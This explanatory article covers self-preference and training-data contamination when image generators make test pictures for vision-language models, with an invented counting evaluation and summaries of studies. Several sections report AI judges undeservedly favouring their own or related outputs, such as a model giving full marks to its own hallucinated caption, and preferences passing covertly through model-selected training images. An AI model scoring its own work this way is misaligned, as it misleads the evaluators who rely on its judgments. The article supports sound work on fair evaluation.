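# Self-preference and training-data contamination in evaluations that use image generators, and the control with a second generator

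## Where an image generator enters an evaluation

An image generator is an AI model that produces or edits images from a text instruction. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers who test vision-language models sometimes need pictures for which no photograph exists, and they can make them with an image generator. If the company that built the generator also built one of the models under test, that model could score well for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. Its training data may have contained similar pictures, or it may favour material related to its own output. Researchers can check for such an effect by repeating the test with pictures from another company's generator and comparing the results.

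According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its language models, such as GPT-6 Astra, analyse images, while its separate GPT Image models create and edit them. A programmer can still ask GPT-6 Astra for a picture, and a built-in tool passes the request to a GPT Image model. An evaluation that credits its pictures to a chat model may therefore leave the actual generator unnamed.

### Why evaluators generate pictures

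One reason to use an image generator in an evaluation is to get new test items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, which raises the chance that a model's training data already contains the questions. In 31.2% of the benchmarks, at least some items came from a language model. Those figures cover mostly written material, but an image generator can similarly produce as many new pictures as the evaluator will pay for.

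Image generators can also fill gaps in photograph collections. In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) built MIMO-Bench, a set of 3,802 questions about crowded scenes in which the object asked about stands among dozens of others of its kind. Their real photographs came from SA-1B, which consists mostly of outdoor scenes, so they used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro to generate indoor scenes and combinations of objects that are hard to find in large numbers.

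A third use is making controlled changes to an image. An editing model can recolour one mug on a shelf and leave the shadows almost unchanged, which a photographer cannot easily do. Mundra and colleagues used inpainting, which fills a chosen region with new image content, to remove distracting objects from scenes, and the tested models then answered more accurately.

### Five roles for the generator

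The generator's place in the procedure decides where an unfair gain could arise. It can take five roles:

- It makes the test pictures, as Gemini did for the indoor scenes in MIMO-Bench.
- It edits photographs. An evaluator might erase a stop sign from a street scene and ask whether a model still reports one.
- It supplies reference images, which serve as the standard for other pictures. A test of drawing software might measure how close each program comes to a generator's version of the same scene.
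- It redraws a picture from a description. In *MMGenBench* (2024), a vision-language model describes an image, a generator draws a new one from the description, and the likeness between the two images gives the description its score.
- It acts as an interactive environment. Given a picture of a phone screen and the instruction to tap "Search", it draws the screen that should come next.

*GUI-GenBench* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) tested whether current image generators are good enough to serve as environments. It gave 12 generators 700 tasks, some asking for one new screen and others for a sequence of five. Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 both scored above 80 out of 100 on single screens, but they did much worse when the instruction gave only the coordinates of a tap. The best generator then scored about 24 out of 100 on whether the new screen showed the requested result, although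 its screens often still looked convincing. No AI agent acted inside these screens, so the scores describe only the generators. An evaluator who added an agent would have to ask how many of its failures came from errors in the generated screens, and whether an agent from the generator's own developer was more familiar with such screens.

### An invented evaluation from prompt to ranking

Suppose researchers want to rank three vision-language models, one each from developers A, B and C, by how well they count objects. Developer A also sells an image generator, and the researchers choose it because it draws well.

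1. The researchers write 500 prompts, such as "a kitchen shelf with seven mugs, three of them red". A's model has no advantage yet, provided that people write the prompts. If A's model writes them, the test may lean towards scenes and wording that are common in its own output.
2. A's generator draws a picture for each prompt. A's model could gain here if A trained it on many other pictures from this generator.
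3. The researchers throw out pictures that do not match their prompts. If they leave this check to A's model, the pictures that survive are the ones on which A's model already agrees with the prompt.
4. They write the answer key. If they copy the numbers from the prompts without counting the mugs, the generator's mistakes pass into the key, and A's model may profit from them.
5. The three models answer the questions. Any familiarity with the generator's style now turns into points. So does any copy of the test pictures in a model's training data.
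6. The researchers score the answers. A number is either right or wrong, which leaves no room for favour. If the task were to describe the shelf, they might use a judge, meaning a model that scores or compares outputs, and a judge from developer A could favour A's description.
7. They average the scores and publish a ranking. A's model comes first.

Step 4 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because generators often draw the wrong number of things. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested more than twenty models on 801 deliberately hard prompts. Nano Banana Pro had the best overall score of the image generators, yet it met every requirement in only 17.1% of the scored tasks on quantity and precision. Suppose A's generator draws eight mugs when the prompt asked for seven, and the answer key has seven. B's model counts eight and loses the point. If A trained its model on pictures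 from this generator paired with their prompts, the model may have learned to link such a picture with "seven", in which case it would get the point for a wrong count.

### Terms for the possible gains

In the invented case, the researchers' choice creates developer overlap, which means that the same developer built both the image generator and an evaluated model (one whose score or rank the evaluation reports). Overlap is a reason to check the result, but it is not by itself evidence that the result is wrong.

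Item contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the test items themselves or near copies. If the researchers put their 500 pictures online and all three developers later collect training data from the web, B's and C's models can benefit as much as A's.

Generator exposure is training on other images from the same generator, which makes its style and recurring patterns familiar to a model even when the test items are new. A's model may have been trained on many other pictures with the same soft lighting, arrangement of stacked mugs and errors in the handles, even if it never processed these shelves.

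Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own or related outputs higher, or choose them more often, than their quality warrants. A judge that gives deservedly high marks to work from its own developer is not showing self-preference. In the invented case, self-preference could enter wherever A's model makes a choice, such as the picture check in step 3 or the judging in step 6.

GUI-GenBench shows how hard it is to detect self-preference from raw scores. Li and colleagues used judges from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, which had also built some of the generators being evaluated. For sequences of screens from Google's Nano Banana Pro, Google's judge gave 69 points, OpenAI's 88 and Alibaba's 92. But Google's judge may give every generator low scores, and it could still favour Google's pictures over the rest. The judges' scores also correlated closely with those of four human experts, at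 between 0.96 and 0.99 for five generators. However, the team calculated each correlation within one generator's pictures, so it would stay the same if a judge added ten points to all of them.

The own-generator advantage is the extra score a model gets on images from its own developer's generator, after allowing for the model's general strength and the images' general difficulty. The invented case shows how this differs from A's model simply being better. The first row below gives the published scores, as percentages of correct answers. The other two rows give possible scores on a second set of images, from a generator that none of the three developers built.

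| Pictures | A's model | B's model | C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's generator | 82 | 78 | 70 |
| From another generator, if A's model is simply better | 76 | 72 | 64 |
| From another generator, if A's model had an advantage | 70 | 72 | 64 |

The models of B and C lose six points each on the second set, so those pictures are harder for everyone by about that much. If A's model also loses six, its lead was real. If it loses twelve, six of them need another explanation. The calculation compares A's lead over the average of B and C on the two sets:

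own-generator advantage = (82 − 74) − (70 − 68) = 6 points

Without those six points, A's model would have scored 76 on the original pictures, two points behind B's. B and C built none of the generators used, so their models are uninvolved, and their scores show how hard each set of pictures is.

The first row alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because it fits both equally well. With a single generator, A's model is always the one with the overlap, so no statistical method can separate the model's strength from the advantage the overlap gives it.

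Tests in other fields show why it matters to allow for strength and difficulty. *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of models that grade the work of AI agents, compares three graders' accuracy on their own work with their accuracy on other models' work. One was 9.1 points more accurate on its own work, one was 15.7 points less accurate, and the third hardly differed. The two large gaps mostly reflected how difficult the particular pieces of work were, though without accounting for difficulty, the first would suggest favouritism and the second its opposite.

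*DevBench* (2026), a test of code-writing models, contains a more formal version of the same adjustment. Its developers had models from three companies write 684 candidate problems each. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the odds of a correct answer from several factors at once. Reduced to its main parts, and leaving out terms for programming language, task type and length, it reads:

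log-odds of a pass = strength of the evaluated model + easiness of the generator's problems + *b* × overlap

Overlap is 1 when one company built both models and 0 otherwise, so *b* measures the own-generator advantage. In this test on code, *b* was small and not statistically significant. A separate test is needed to establish whether the same is true for images.

### Why fresh pictures do not solve the problem

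A common defence against contamination is to make new items after the evaluated models have finished training. This prevents item contamination unless the generator repeats itself so closely that the training data could already contain a near copy of a new picture.

Generating another 500 pictures with A's generator and keeping them secret does not remove generator exposure, because the new pictures are still in a style that A's model may know from training. Similarly, a student who has worked through ten years of one examiner's papers knows how that examiner likes to set questions, even without having read this year's. Bean and colleagues warn about "closely-related information" as well as memorised test items, and they recommend a contamination check whenever a language model has written the items.

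Exposure also varies in degree, and models other than A's may have it. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's generators produce 4 billion images a week. If such images spread across the web and into training data, B's and C's models will have been exposed to the style too. The own-generator advantage then measures only how much more A's model gains than the others do.

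### Who builds both kinds of model

Developer overlap is hard to avoid with the best generators of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks generators by users' votes between pairs of pictures. In late September 2026, seven companies held the top 21 places: OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance. All seven also have vision-language models in a ranking that Arena (2026) published in March, which lists SpaceXAI under its earlier name, xAI. The highest-placed generator from a company not in Arena's ranking was Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [flex], in 22nd place.

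Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-Image-2.6, in November, and Google has released Nano Banana 3, in December. In *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, Alessio and Segaran (2026) call it the company's most precise image model. Microsoft announced its current family in August, in *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

| Developer | Recent image generator | Release | Vision-language models in Arena's March 2026 ranking |
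|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 3 | December 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2.6 | November 2026 | Yes |
| Tencent | HunyuanImage 3.5 (preview) | September 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2.6 | August 2026 | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | August 2026 | Yes, as xAI |
| Alibaba | Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | July 2026 | Yes |
| ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Pro | July 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Image | July 2026 | Yes |
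| Baidu | ERNIE Image | April 2026 | Yes |
| Ideogram | Ideogram 4.0 | June 2026 | No |
| Recraft | Recraft V4.1 | May 2026 | No |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.2 | November 2025 | No |
| Midjourney | Midjourney v7 Alpha | April 2025 | No |

A "No" in the last column means only that Arena did not rank such a model, and the company may still have one. A "Yes" can cover both close and loose ties between a company's models. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes the company's generators as "built on Gemini", which is also the name of its vision-language family. That suggests a closer tie than common ownership.

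Ordinary comparisons of vision-language models include many companies that also make image generators. HKU Business School tested 28 models released before January 2026 and named ten of the developers. Eight of the ten have a generator on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. The exceptions are 01.AI and Anthropic. According to Anthropic's help page *Can Claude produce images?*, its model Claude reads images but does not generate photos or illustrations.

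Claude can therefore serve as an uninvolved model in most evaluations with generated pictures. But it also writes code that displays diagrams and charts, and pictures made this way can be accurate. On GenOlympiad's hard prompts, GPT-6 Astra drew the requested scenes by writing web pages and met every requirement in 40.5% of the scored tasks, compared with 23.9% for the best image generator. If evaluators have Claude draw their test diagrams in code, Anthropic has the same kind of overlap as any other developer whose model makes the test pictures.

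## How generated images can reach a model's training data

Generator exposure occurs only if pictures from the generator end up in a model's training data. A developer may make such pictures for training, keep ones that customers made with its products, or collect them from the web without knowing where they came from. Companies publish little about this, but two recent laws require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires a summary of the training data, and the form for that summary covers scraped data, user data and synthetic data (material made by AI models), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A California law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to describe their training data on their websites, according to CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*.

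### Pictures made for training

A developer can use its own image generator to make thousands of pictures to specification, pair each with a question and an answer, and train its vision-language model on the result. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, states that the company made synthetic training data with "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models". That family includes image generators, such as Gemini 3 Pro Image, as well as models that answer in text, and Google does not name the ones it used. The summary form has a box for synthetic images but no field for their number, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google trained a Gemini model on a few pictures from its generators or on millions.

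OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than one billion images, and the model's training text included synthetic data, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* adds that the company develops its systems with synthetic data and that its datasets include images. These statements don't establish whether any of the images were synthetic.

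Google's image generators and vision-language models are also linked in a way that does not depend on training on generated images. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card*, the company built this generator on Gemini 3 Pro, a vision-language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a newer generator and Gemini 3 Flash. If Gemini 3 Pro learned from ordinary photographs what a typical kitchen shelf looks like, a generator built on it may draw that kind of shelf. Gemini 3 Pro would then read the picture easily without having trained on any generated images. If a Gemini model scores highest on images from a Gemini generator, the score alone is not enough to tell whether the cause is training on generated images or this shared origin.

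### Pictures kept from products

Generated images can reach training data through stored user chats. If a user asks a chatbot for a picture of a shelf with seven mugs, gets eight and complains, the stored conversation contains a prompt, a generated image and a correction, which makes it useful training material. Google trains its models on user chats with Gemini Apps, subject to its terms of service and to consent where the law requires it. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists user data. Neither description separates generated images from text or uploaded photographs. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of how open AI companies are, gave Google no credit on the question of which products supply most of its usage data.

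Even a small share of such images could make a large training set. At OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week, keeping one in ten thousand would add up to 400,000 a week.

### Pictures collected from the web

People post generated pictures with captions, and a crawler (a program that copies web pages) collects both. If the pair passes the developer's filters, it is added to the training data. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, write that AI models produce a growing share of the web's labelled content, but give no figure. Google removes duplicates and filters its data for safety and quality. It does not mention a filter for generated images, although its list of filters may be incomplete.

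Dates sometimes rule this route out. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off of Gemini 3 Pro. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 in November 2025, so web pages from before the cut-off cannot contain FLUX.2 pictures. But Google says it may update its models after that date, so evaluators need the cut-off for the exact version they are testing.

The published summaries are often too vague to settle such questions. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, gave most of the summaries it assessed a C for transparency in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models for which the group found no summary, including the image generators Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and FLUX.2 [pro].

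A high transparency score does not guarantee much detail about generated images. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026) assessed a Google summary that is nearly identical to the one for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The section on synthetic and other data scored 78% for transparency, compared with 7% for the section on public datasets, but the summary does not give the number of generated images Google used.

### Training sets that cross company lines

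A model can also train on pictures from another company's generator, and researchers have published datasets for this purpose. For *Echo-4o*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make about 180,000 pictures. About 38,000 show surreal scenes, 73,000 combine elements from several reference images, and 68,000 follow complicated instructions. The team trained Bagel, a ByteDance model that both reads and draws images, on these pictures and called the result Echo-4o. Training on the same pictures also improved two other models, OmniGen2 and BLIP3-o.

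Ye and colleagues describe two earlier examples. Researchers used ShareGPT-4o-Image, another dataset of GPT-4o pictures, to teach DeepSeek's Janus-Pro to generate and edit images. BLIP3-o had already been trained on about 10,000 GPT-4o images with matching text.

All of these projects aimed to make models better at drawing. Echo-4o may also have become better at answering questions about GPT-4o's pictures, because the training changed the parts of the model that read images as well as those that draw them.

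Echo-4o was trained on about 180,000 pictures generated by GPT-4o, so it is not an uninvolved baseline in an evaluation that uses GPT-4o's pictures, even though OpenAI did not build it. The dataset is public, so other developers may have used it too. Evaluators should therefore check a model's documentation for such datasets before treating the model as uninvolved.

### What exposure could teach

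A model could become familiar with a generator's textures. *PolyGen* (Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues, 2026) describes compression artefacts in pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Pictures from another generator, SDXL-Turbo, emphasise coarse structure over fine detail.

A model could also learn the typical layouts of a generator's images. Ye and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tends to put objects against a clean background even when the prompt does not ask for one. When they requested a violin and two pairs of chopsticks, it drew those objects and nothing else. A model trained on many such images may pick out and count the objects in new ones more easily.

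The text paired with generated images affects whether a model learns the generator's errors. For example, when GPT-4o drew three watches instead of four, Ye and colleagues changed the description to "three". A model trained on the corrected pair learns to count properly. With the original description, it could have learned the kind of miscount that earns points when evaluators copy the answer key from the prompts.

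Hu, Rostami and Thomason showed that a model can pick up and exaggerate a generator's style. They started with 1,000 captions and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own pictures for ten rounds. Its pictures became more saturated than those it made after similar training on photographs, and they lost background details that the captions did not mention. But the experiment tested an image generator, and a vision-language model might not pick up the same tendencies.

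### How recognisable a generator's pictures are

Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, tested whether a picture reveals which generator made it. They gave 280 prompts to 19 generators, including some from OpenAI, Midjourney and Alibaba, and collected over 150,000 images. To find the source of an unlabelled picture, they took four steps:

1. They sent the picture's prompt to all 19 generators and collected *k* pictures from each.
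2. They turned every picture into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model that gives similar lists to pictures with similar content.
3. They averaged the *k* lists from each generator *i* to find its centre, *cᵢ*.
4. They compared these centres with *e*, the list for the unlabelled picture, and chose the closest:

predicted generator = the *i* with the smallest distance ‖*e* − *cᵢ*‖

This simple method identified the right generator about 87% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Accuracy was about 57% with only one comparison picture per generator and levelled off at 10 to 15 pictures.

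The method also distinguished closely related generators, confusing the medium and large sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 in only about 3% of cases and two versions of FLUX in about 3.8%. Exposure to an older generator's pictures may therefore help only a little with its successor's, although two versions can differ visibly and still share many traits.

The prompt strongly affected how distinct each generator's pictures were. For some prompts, the pictures from each of the 19 generators formed a separate group, but for one prompt this was true of only about a fifth of the generators. An evaluation that used prompts like that one would give a model less of a signature to exploit.

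Exposure to A's pictures can give a model an own-generator advantage only if those pictures have some signature of this kind. Without one, training on them would help the model just as much with every other generator's pictures. But a signature does not prove an advantage, because recognising a picture's source does not answer the question about it. For example, the signature may be in the lighting while the question is about the number of mugs.

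This experiment also differs from a real evaluation because Naseh and colleagues always compared pictures made from the same prompt. They showed that each generator has its own way of drawing a particular scene, but this helps a model on new test items only if the generator's style carries over from one scene to another. If a generator draws mugs and trains in unrelated ways, training on its pictures of trains will not help a model much with its pictures of mugs.

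### What training on generated pictures changes

*VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models on generated pictures and measured the effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote each question, its answer and a prompt for a matching picture. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image drew the picture, and Gemini-3-Pro rejected pictures that did not fit the answer. The final dataset has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 for each of ten skills such as judging depth or direction.

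The check removed most of the generator's errors. The researchers inspected a sample of 140 pictures and found 31 that were wrong. Gemini-3-Pro had accepted 100 of the 140, and only one of those was wrong, a picture of a sailboat pointing right when the answer said left. A model trained on this dataset therefore had little chance of learning the generator's mistakes as correct answers.

The team trained models from Alibaba (Qwen), Xiaomi (MiMo) and Meta (Llama). All three improved on every test of visual perception. The table gives four of the five scores before and after training, in per cent.

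| Model | MMVP (pairs of similar images) | CV-Bench-2D (position and number) | CV-Bench-3D (depth and distance) | RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.3 → 42.0 | 67.3 → 72.4 | 66.0 → 76.5 | 65.0 → 66.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 43.3 → 57.3 | 74.3 → 79.0 | 72.3 → 83.7 | 65.9 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 42.7 → 46.7 | 70.4 → 71.7 | 74.4 → 75.3 | 63.0 → 64.6 |

Zhou and colleagues then compared two generators by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-3B for a single skill, once on 1,000 pictures from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image and once on 1,000 from Alibaba's own Qwen-Image-2512. The model gained 7.9 points on CV-Bench-3D with either set. On four other tests, it gained 0.3 to 0.8 points more with Google's pictures. The Qwen model did not benefit more from pictures by its own developer's generator, but differences this small, for one skill and one model, are weak evidence.

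The tests were all existing public benchmarks, and none used new pictures from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image or Qwen-Image. The gains therefore show that the models learned skills that also work on other images. VisionFoundry did not measure whether generator exposure gives models an extra gain on pictures from the generator used in training. To measure that, researchers would have to train models on pictures from one generator, then test them on new pictures from that generator and from others.

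PolyGen examines the related question of whether training on one generator's pictures makes a model worse at handling other images. Brusini and colleagues trained CLIP-type models, which match images with text, on 500,000 generated pictures. All the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in one run and from four generators in another. The table shows the results with one picture per caption. In the first three tests, the model labels photographs or matches them with captions without further training. In the last, researchers train a simple classifier on the features the model extracts from images.

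| Test | One generator | Four generators |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 8.15 | 8.92 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Simple classifier on image features | 49.1 | 48.9 |

Variety helped with the first three tasks and made almost no difference to the fourth. The paper's headline gain of 19% is much larger, but it also reflects training on four pictures per caption. That change alone, with a single generator, produced a gain of 14.1%.

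Brusini and colleagues say variety helps because a model trained on images from one generator relies on that generator's textures and other quirks, which are useless for photographs. The newer generators in the mix also follow prompts more closely than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which could account for part of the gain. However, the team reports that mixtures did better than the newer generators alone.

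If their explanation is right, the same quirks that make a model less accurate on photographs could make it more accurate on new images from the generator that made its training images. PolyGen does not test this, because it did not evaluate its models on new images from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Preferences that pass through the choice of images

Developers also use models to select training images, as Zhou and colleagues did with Gemini-3-Pro. Kim, Kim and colleagues showed in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision–Language Models* (October 2026) that this selection can pass on a preference even when the images look almost identical.

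The researchers took 8,000 photographs with captions written by people and made eight versions of each, with tiny changes in cropping, brightness, colour and compression. They then trained several copies of a vision-language model to name the owl as their favourite animal. For each photograph, these "curators" selected the version for which they gave the human caption the highest probability. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the selected versions and their captions, then asked it to choose among eight animals without showing it any images. For comparison, they trained other students on the selections of curators with no favourite animal.

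Qwen3-VL answered "owl" 39.1% of the time after training on data selected by owl-preferring curators, and 28.6% of the time after neutral selection. In three other models, the share of "owl" answers rose by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, but the probability they assigned to "owl" rose by at least twice the typical difference between two neutral groups. To check that the curators' particular choices mattered, the team also trained students on randomly altered selections. Students of the owl-preferring curators showed a stronger preference for owls than these students in 235 of 240 comparisons.

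The effect has limits. When the researchers asked for an animal without listing options, the students did not consistently name owls more often. The researchers had also deliberately trained the preference into the curators. The images were photographs, though Kim and colleagues mention another experiment in which a preference for a fruit passed between Qwen-Image models through generated pictures.

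Kim and colleagues tried four combinations in which the curator and the student came from different base models, and none met their criterion for a transferred preference. This result is relevant to developer overlap because it suggests that preferences pass more easily within one developer's family of models than between companies. If a developer's current model favours pictures from the company's own generator and selects the training images for its successor, the successor might acquire the same preference. Kim and colleagues did not test preferences of that kind, and a model that favours certain pictures would not necessarily answer questions about them more accurately.

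## When models favour related outputs

Self-preference can unfairly raise a model's score even if its training data contains no generated pictures. Most research on self-preference concerns text, where one language model grades answers written by several models. Researchers know much less about self-preference in vision-language models that read pictures from a related generator.

### Self-preference in written answers

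In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked language models to compare their own texts with texts by other models. The models could to some extent tell which texts were theirs, and they tended to prefer them. This suggested that models rate their own texts higher because they recognise them.

But a model may also prefer its own answer because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems, and found that much of the apparent self-preference reflected real quality, since strong models often chose their own answers because they were right. Some undeserved preference remained. When Llama-3.3-70B's own answer was the worse one, the model still preferred it 82% of the time on one set of tasks and 44% on another, averaged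 over seven rival models.

Even when a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, the cause may not be self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a question will often misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compare a judge's choices with those it makes when none of the answers is its own. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, and another model's wrong answer 55% of the time on equally hard questions. Self-preference could then account for only five percentage points.

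The same comparison works for the picture check in the hypothetical mug evaluation. If A's model accepts many faulty pictures from A's generator, the researchers should find out how many faulty pictures it accepts from other generators before calling the model biased.

### Philautia-Eval and the judging of captions

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, measured self-preference in vision-language models with a method they call Philautia-Eval. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, producing 54,000 captions. Each model then scored every caption twice, once with human captions for reference and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

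The method separates preference from quality in three steps:

1. It averages the scores that each judge *j* gave to the captions of each model *i*.
2. It puts the judges on one scale. From each average it subtracts judge *j*'s overall mean, then divides by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of that judge's averages. A lenient judge and a strict one now count equally.
3. It repeats the operation for each caption writer *i*, across the twelve judges. If every judge likes a model's captions, this step removes the shared part of their approval.

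Self-preference can be measured by comparing how far each judge rates a model's captions above or below the average score that judge gives. Suppose judge A rates its own captions 10 points above its average, while judges B and C rate those captions 5 points above theirs. All three judges rate the captions above average, but A's extra 5 points suggest self-preference. The own-generator advantage uses the same kind of comparison.

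All twelve models had positive self-preference scores, both with and without reference captions. The table shows seven of the models. If no model favoured its own captions, each score would be about as likely to be negative as positive, and the chance of all twelve being positive would be roughly one in 4,000.

| Model | Self-preference score with reference captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
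| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

The sizes of these scores are less reliable than their signs. Molmo's score falls by two thirds without the reference captions. Qwen's score with the reference captions is low partly because another judge, LLaVA-1.5, rated Qwen's captions exceptionally low; without that judge, Qwen's score rises to 0.93. With twelve judges, no score can exceed about 3.3, so a score of 3.02 for InternVL means that InternVL was almost the only judge to rate its captions highly. The score does not measure how many points the captions gained, because even a small difference in points can produce a large score if the other eleven judges agree closely.

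The method also treats the judges' shared opinion as the measure of quality, so a model that correctly noticed a merit in its own captions that the other judges missed would appear biased. But at least one model's score for its own caption does look like a plain error. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most judges marked the caption down, but Gemini gave it full marks.

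Some models also favoured related models. Among the four models based on Alibaba's Qwen, 9 of the 12 scores for one another were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. LLaVA-NeXT reuses a trained component and some training data from LLaVA-1.5, which may explain the preference. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other, and Koyama and colleagues could not determine the cause.

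Their remedy is a panel of judges called Pomms, which combines several models' scores using weights fitted to human ratings. A panel of five had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. The panel matched one set of human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did (a rank correlation of 0.564 against 0.561) and another slightly worse (0.590 against 0.615). It costs more to run because five models must score every caption.

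Philautia-Eval tested models as judges of captions, using only photographs. It did not test whether a model answers questions more accurately about pictures from a related generator. A panel such as Pomms would have nothing to correct in a counting test with a fixed answer key.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three large language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the trained copies.

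Their leakage score compares the same student's win rates under two judges. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, the average is 50%, and the rate under GPT-4o is 20% higher than the average. The researchers made the same calculation for Gemini's student and averaged the two results. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%.

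The team distinguished three ways in which the model that writes the training data can be related to the judge. They may be the same model. One may inherit from the other, either through further training or by learning from its outputs. Or they may belong to the same family, with a similar design and overlapping training data. The table gives the average leakage for each relationship and a possible counterpart in an evaluation that uses generated images.

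| Relation between data writer and judge | Leakage score | Counterpart for an image generator and an evaluated model |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | One network draws the pictures and answers questions about them |
| Inheritance | 19.3% and 22.3% in two tests | The generator grew out of the evaluated model, or the evaluated model trained on the generator's pictures |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% | Two current models from one developer share training data but no parts |
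| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% | The developer's generator is several versions older than the evaluated model |

By this scheme, Gemini 3 Pro Image inherits from Gemini 3 Pro, and Echo-4o inherits from GPT-4o, although Echo-4o and GPT-4o have different developers. In text, judges' favouritism differed greatly between close and distant relations. It is unknown whether pictures follow the same order, because the percentages measure favouritism towards written answers, and reading a picture is a different task.

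Leakage was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, and larger for subjective tasks such as writing. It also grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared.

The judges did not seem to need to recognise their own students' texts in order to favour them. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked the judges to identify those texts, they did about as well as guessing. But a small language model trained for this task identified which of three students had written a text 82.4% of the time, so the texts carried traces of the students' training. Rewriting the texts to remove their style cut leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

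Evaluators cannot rule out self-preference in a vision-language model by asking it which pictures came from its developer's generator. The model might fail to identify them and still benefit from their style.

### One network that draws and reads

An image generator and the model that answers questions about its pictures are most closely related when they are the same network. Koyama and colleagues describe a mechanism that could matter in this case. A model tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability, and a model acting as a judge tends to favour such text, so a model that judges its own text may favour it. This explanation does not directly apply when an ordinary vision-language model reads a generated picture, because the model assigns probabilities to words but not to pictures. It might apply to a network that also generates pictures.

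*UniEval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such networks on their own pictures. Each network drew four pictures for each of 1,234 prompts, then answered multiple-choice questions about them, 4,231 in all. The choices included "N/A or Unknown" for when the requested feature was missing. The prompt determined the correct answer, so a network scored only if it drew the feature and then recognised it, or if it made two errors that cancelled out, as with the miscounted mugs in the invented evaluation.

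DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B had the highest score, 0.572 out of 1. It answered "N/A or Unknown" only 7% of the time, and the researchers credit it with a good understanding of its own pictures. They also had an outside model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, read the networks' pictures. Qwen chose "N/A or Unknown" more often and generally gave lower scores than the networks gave themselves.

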